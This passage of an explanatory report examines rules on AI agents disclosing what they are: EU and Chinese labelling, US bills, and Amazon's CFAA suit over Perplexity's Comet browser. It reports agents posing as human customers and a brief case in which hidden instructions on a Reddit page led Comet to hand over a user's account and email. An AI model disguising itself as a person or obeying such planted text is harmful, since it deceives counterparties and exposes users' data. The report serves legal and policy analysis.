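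China also differs in how it treats users who don't want a visible label. A company can leave the label off if the user asks and accepts responsibility for labelling the content, but it must then keep a record for at least six months. Investigators can use the record to trace the user, though only after somebody has complained. The rules mainly concern content that people publish, so they too would do little to help a hotel owner reading her email.

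In the United States, Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) would encourage providers of AI agents to register by giving their agents access to large online platforms. The bill, S. 5051, is not yet law. Under the discussion draft from June, users of any online platform with more than 50 million American customers a month would have the right to let an agent manage their accounts. The platform would have to provide an interface for agents on fair terms. Before an agent could use the interface, its provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

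Registered agents would have to act in the user's interest, keep records of what they did, and not pass their authority to another company's AI without permission. The FTC could remove a provider from the register if its agents broke these rules, and platforms could refuse unregistered agents. Registration would therefore work like a mark showing that an item is genuine. The FTC could let providers vouch for themselves at first and would have 180 days to evaluate them, so a dishonest provider might have access for several months. People who ran agents only for themselves would also have to register.

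Warner's draft is mainly about competition between platforms and agents. The hotel is far too small for the draft's access rules to apply, and the owner would not learn from registration that software had written to her.

### Who would notice a silent agent?

Banks and sorting machines catch forged banknotes that shops miss, but nobody routinely checks old emails to see whether a person wrote them. If the agent gets its discount without disclosing that it is an AI, the hotel owner believes she bargained with Maria Keller and has no reason to complain. Complaints will mostly come from people who dealt with agents clumsy enough to be noticed, so they will be a poor guide to how many agents fail to disclose what they are.

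Regulators have one advantage over Newton, who had to find coiners in hiding: most agents are sold openly. An authority can buy one, tell it to haggle with a test inbox while posing as a human, and read the messages it sends. Testing fifty popular agents this way would cost very little. Market surveillance authorities can also demand a provider's documentation and source code. Consumer groups and competitors could run the same tests and file a complaint without being victims themselves.

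The duty should therefore work fairly well on established companies, which have products to test and money to lose. If their agents refuse to pose as people, casual deceivers also lose their easiest tools. But the duty won't stop someone who builds an agent at home from an open-weight model and free software. Article 50 doesn't apply to models, and the guidelines exempt the makers of free components. The person who assembles the agent might count as its provider, because the exemption for personal use covers only users, but an authority would first have to find out that the agent existed.

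The rules cover foreign companies if people in the EU use what their systems produce, except for uses that the companies could not foresee or did not authorise. Fines are hard to collect from a company with no office or assets in Europe. Criminals who use agents for romance scams are already committing fraud, so a transparency rule is unlikely to make them label their messages.

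## May a website turn away an agent that hides what it is?

The EU's disclosure duty protects people who deal with agents, so it does little for a shop when an agent checks out without contacting anyone. In the United States, Amazon has so far failed to use an anti-hacking law to shut out such an agent. A federal appeals court decided in August 2026 that a company probably doesn't break that law by supplying an agent that works through the customer's own browser. American websites can still block any agent they recognise and ban agents in their terms of service.

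### Amazon and the Comet browser

The agent is the Assistant in Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity. A customer logged in to Amazon can ask it to find and buy a product. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products had no permission to use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to give the Assistant a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Comet sent the same string as Google Chrome.

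Amazon tried to stop Perplexity with technical blocks and a demand letter. When these failed, it sued in November 2025 under both the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 law against breaking into computers, and a similar California law. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information and caused a loss of at least $5,000.

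On 9 March 2026 a district court barred the Assistant from the Amazon store while the case continued. Judge Maxine Chesney found the decision a close one, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The main precedent concerned Power Ventures, which collected people's social media updates on one page with their permission and carried on after Facebook told it to stop. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that in 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform could withdraw a company's access even if users had shared their passwords with it. By the same reasoning, a customer's permission could not override Amazon's refusal.

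The Ninth Circuit suspended the order during the appeal and set it aside on 4 August. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, according to FindLaw (2026). The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case has gone back to the district court, and no later ruling appears to have become public by early December.

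### Who accesses the website?

The appeal turned on how the Assistant works. Suppose the woman uses it to buy her running shoes from Amazon:

1. Comet, running on her laptop, requests a page from Amazon and sends the cookie that shows she has logged in.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers with her instructions.
3. An AI model on those servers chooses the next step, such as clicking on a pair of shoes, and the servers send it to her laptop.
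4. The Assistant clicks, and her browser sends the resulting request to Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. According to the podcast Law Disrupted, Perplexity compared its Comet browser with Apple's Safari. Apple supplies Safari, but nobody would say that Apple visits every website Safari's users visit.

The court agreed. To "access" a computer under the CFAA means to enter it, and the law punishes "whoever" does so, which means a person or a company. The judges concluded that the woman was the one accessing Amazon, because the Assistant was a tool, however advanced, and Perplexity only received screenshots and sent back instructions. Power Ventures was different because its own systems had caused messages to appear on Facebook without going through a user's computer.

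The CFAA is also a criminal law, and courts resolve ambiguities in criminal laws in the defendant's favour. The judges worried that Amazon's interpretation could make customers criminals for helping Perplexity gain access. They also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*. Amazon had argued, for example, that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price.

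The court's distinction is less convincing technically. Amazon's lawyer argued that the shopping would stop if someone cut the connection to Perplexity, so the customer could not be doing it alone. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a technical analysis, replies that Perplexity could build a smaller model into the browser. The agent would then work without the connection, and Amazon would probably object just as much. But the analysis also points out that a company could send commands that a customer never asked for through her browser. A request from her laptop is therefore weak evidence that she decided to make it.

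The ruling also gives operators a reason to choose the design that is harder to identify. An agent that runs on its operator's servers can sign its requests, but its operator faces more legal risk under the CFAA because the agent contacts websites directly. An agent that runs in the customer's browser carries less legal risk, but it can't safely hold the operator's secret signing key, and websites have fewer clues for detecting it.

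### What the court did not decide

The court judged only whether Amazon was likely to win on the evidence so far. Because it found that Perplexity did not access Amazon's computers, it did not need to decide whether Amazon could refuse permission on the customer's behalf.

The answer may differ for cloud agents, such as the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work, which presumably contacts websites from OpenAI's servers. Cooley also warns that the result could change if an agent has more autonomy or a company has more control over its agent.

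Amazon might still succeed with a contract or tort claim. In 2022 the data company hiQ won a CFAA ruling that let it collect public LinkedIn profiles, but the district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and using fake profiles. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

A footnote in the Amazon ruling confirms that Amazon can regulate access through its terms of service. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomed the decision, but Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and published the post on his blog, asked what it meant for Perplexity's users. They are the ones who accepted Amazon's terms. Amazon might not want to sue a customer over a small purchase, but it could close her account if it could tell that she had used an agent.

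The court also didn't decide whether agents have to identify themselves. Perplexity won because it had not accessed Amazon's computers, so the ruling doesn't give the company a right to pass off the Assistant as a person using Chrome.

### Amazon's case for knowing

Amazon alleged in its complaint that the Assistant posed as a human customer. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves, and the company argued that it needed to know who was entering private accounts to protect customers' data.

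The browser company Brave showed that hidden instructions on a Reddit page could make Comet hand over a user's Perplexity account and email when the user had asked only for a summary of the page. If Amazon knew an agent was shopping, it could ask the customer to confirm an expensive order, or block an agent with a known flaw until its operator fixed it. But the judges found Amazon's security argument unconvincing, and Educated Guesswork doubts that such attacks are worse for Amazon than the flaws it tolerates in ordinary browsers.

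Amazon also has a commercial reason to object. Sellers pay for their products to appear high in its search results, and an agent can ignore these advertisements. That would suit many customers, but it would make Amazon's advertising less valuable.

Perplexity had a better excuse for using Chrome's name than you would gather from Amazon's complaint. Websites often switch off features for browsers they don't recognise, so the small browser Vivaldi mostly sends Chrome's identifying string too. Chrome's own string includes the names Mozilla and Safari for similar reasons. This explains why Comet needed a familiar browser name, but the Assistant could have kept that name and added a separate line to show that an agent was acting, as signed agents already do.

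### The case for undisclosed automation

Perplexity's supporters were more worried about who would control people's software. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group filed with Mozilla and others, argued that Amazon's theory would let websites forbid password managers and screen readers. In 2020 Facebook had threatened to use anti-hacking laws against the makers of an alternative browser because the browser changed how Facebook looked. The brief also warned that large shops could use such laws against price-comparison tools. Judge Milan Smith accepted part of this argument, writing that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

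Journalists and researchers also have a reason to avoid disclosure, because a person or company that knows about a test might behave better. In 2016 ProPublica used software that simulated an ordinary Amazon customer and found that Amazon's ranking hid the best deals from many shoppers. Researchers used automated browsers to send enquiries to Airbnb hosts, who were 16% less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names than otherwise identical guests with distinctively white names.

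The *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which the group filed jointly with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues that companies could use a threatening letter to stop research they dislike. It cites a survey of 167 researchers that found more than 100 studies of the social network X had changed direction, stalled or ended. Over half of those interviewed said they feared X would sue them.

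These examples are a strong argument against letting a website turn its own rules into criminal law, but a weaker one for letting a shopping agent hide what it is. ProPublica's test would have failed if Amazon had recognised it, whereas the woman's agent can usually buy the same shoes under its own name if Amazon lets it in.

### The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act

Publishers want Congress to make bots disclose what they are. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Laurel Lee, Valerie Foushee and Gus Bilirakis introduced H.R. 9915, the *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill defines a bot as software that "retrieves, scans, indexes, scrapes, or otherwise accesses" a website, and it expressly includes AI agents. The definition also includes "client" and "user agent", so read literally it covers browsers such as Chrome, which the sponsors probably didn't intend.

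A "stealth bot" is one that doesn't disclose its identity and purpose in advance. To disclose these, a bot would have to give an accurate user-agent string and say what it will do with the page, such as index it for a search engine or use it to train an AI model.

The bill contains two prohibitions:

- Nobody may use a stealth bot in a way that would probably harm a website or put a burden on its "technical or commercial operation".
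- Nobody may intentionally disguise a bot as a human user in connection with a generative AI model or service.

The first would cover a scraper that overloads a newspaper's server. It might also cover a shopping agent that doesn't overload anything, because Amazon could argue that ignoring advertisements burdens its commercial operation. The second requires no harm. It could easily cover Comet, although Perplexity might reply that it used Chrome's name to make websites work, not to make the Assistant look human.

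The FTC could seek up to $53,000 for each violation, or ask a court to stop the conduct. State attorneys general could sue too, but the bill gives websites no right to sue. It also doesn't define what counts as one violation. If a court counted every visit, a thousand disguised visits could cost an operator up to $53 million. The law would take effect 180 days after enactment.

Lee argues that website operators are too often "left in the dark" about who is using their systems, according to The Ripon Advance's *Lee’s bipartisan bill would create transparency standards to help thwart stealth bots*. The New York Times, News Corp, Condé Nast and Reddit support the bill. News/Media Alliance, the publishers' association behind the campaign, wants more than transparency. Its *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Resource Center* describes the bill as a way to block bad bots and as the first step towards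 a healthy market for news content. Knowing a bot's name is useful to publishers mainly because they can then refuse or charge it.

The bill relies on a user-agent string, which anyone can fake, and doesn't require a signature. A dishonest AI company could keep identifying its crawler as Chrome, and the FTC would have to trace the crawler to the company before it could seek a penalty. Meanwhile, websites might block companies that identify their crawlers honestly.

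The bill was still with the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on 23 September, according to Brown's *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping* (2026). A week later, Stan's *300 publishers take their fight against AI stealth bots to Congress* (2026) described the publishers' lobbying in Washington. No vote appears to have followed by early December. New York's legislature passed a narrower bill for news websites in June. In *New York Ends Legislative Session Focused on Surveillance Pricing and Website Crawlers* (2026), Clark Hill did not expect the governor to act on it until after the November election.

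### Would it catch journalists and security testers?

The federal bill contains no exemption for journalism, research or security testing. Brown gives the example of a researcher who sends requests from different places to see whether a shop charges some customers more. If the researcher gave their name and explained the experiment in each request, the shop could show normal prices until the experiment ended.

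The risk of breaking these rules depends on the tool. ProPublica's program involved no generative AI, so it probably would not have broken either rule if it had used little of Amazon's capacity. A reporter who ran the same test today with an AI agent posing as a shopper might break the second rule, even if the agent loaded only ten pages. Security researchers such as Nilforushan and colleagues, who tested their disguised agent on protected live websites, might also break it.

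Daly and Noble (2026), in *The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Doesn’t Target Bad Bots*, argue for EFF that the bill would miss bad bots and hurt everyone else. They accept that malicious or badly configured bots are a growing problem and can slow websites down or take them offline. A narrower law could deal with that damage directly, whether or not the bot identified itself. An exemption for research would also help, but somebody would have to decide who counts as a researcher, and companies that scrape for profit would have a strong reason to apply.

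### If websites had to admit honest agents

An operator has little reason to identify its agent if websites then block it. Suppose a successful visit is worth *B* to the operator, websites catch a disguised agent with probability *q*, and each catch costs the operator an extra *L*. If websites admit a share *r* of the agents that identify themselves, honesty pays better than disguise when

*r* > 1 − *q*(1 + *L*/*B*).

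If a visit is worth $2 and websites catch one disguised agent in ten, with no penalty beyond losing the visit, honesty pays only if websites admit more than 90% of honest agents. If getting caught also costs $8, the threshold falls to 50%.

A $53,000 penalty for each disguised visit would make disguise unprofitable even if the FTC punished only one in 26,000. But if websites could still refuse every honest agent, many operators would stay away, and the woman would have to buy the shoes herself. A right of entry would set *r* to 1, so operators would do better by identifying their agents even with poor detection and no fines. Warner's AI AGENT Act would give registered agents such a right on the largest platforms.

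The right would also have to cover the terms of entry, or a shop could admit the woman's agent and charge it £10 more for the shoes. Websites would also need to limit how many requests an agent makes and to refuse agents with serious security flaws. Amazon gave security as a reason to exclude Comet, so a regulator or court would have to decide when such a reason was genuine.

Publishers would gain little from this bargain, because they want to know which crawlers are visiting so that they can refuse them. As a compromise, they could admit only agents acting for a user who could open the page herself. A newspaper subscriber's agent could then summarise an article for her, but the agent's operator would not be allowed to keep the text to train a model. The newspaper would still have trouble finding out if the operator did so.

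For most purposes, an agent could declare that it was software without a signature, because a person would rarely gain by pretending to be an agent unless the shop treated agents better. The shop would need a signature only if the agent also claimed to come from a particular operator. Allowing unsigned declarations would help agents that run in the user's own browser, since they can't safely sign for their operator.

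Websites would still have to look for disguised agents, and they would be wrong about a larger share of the visitors they flagged. In the earlier example of a million visits, the better detector flagged 19,000 of the 20,000 undeclared agents and 9,800 people. If 15,000 of those agents identified themselves, the same detector would flag only 4,750 agents but still 9,800 people. The human share of flagged visitors would rise from about one-third to about two-thirds.
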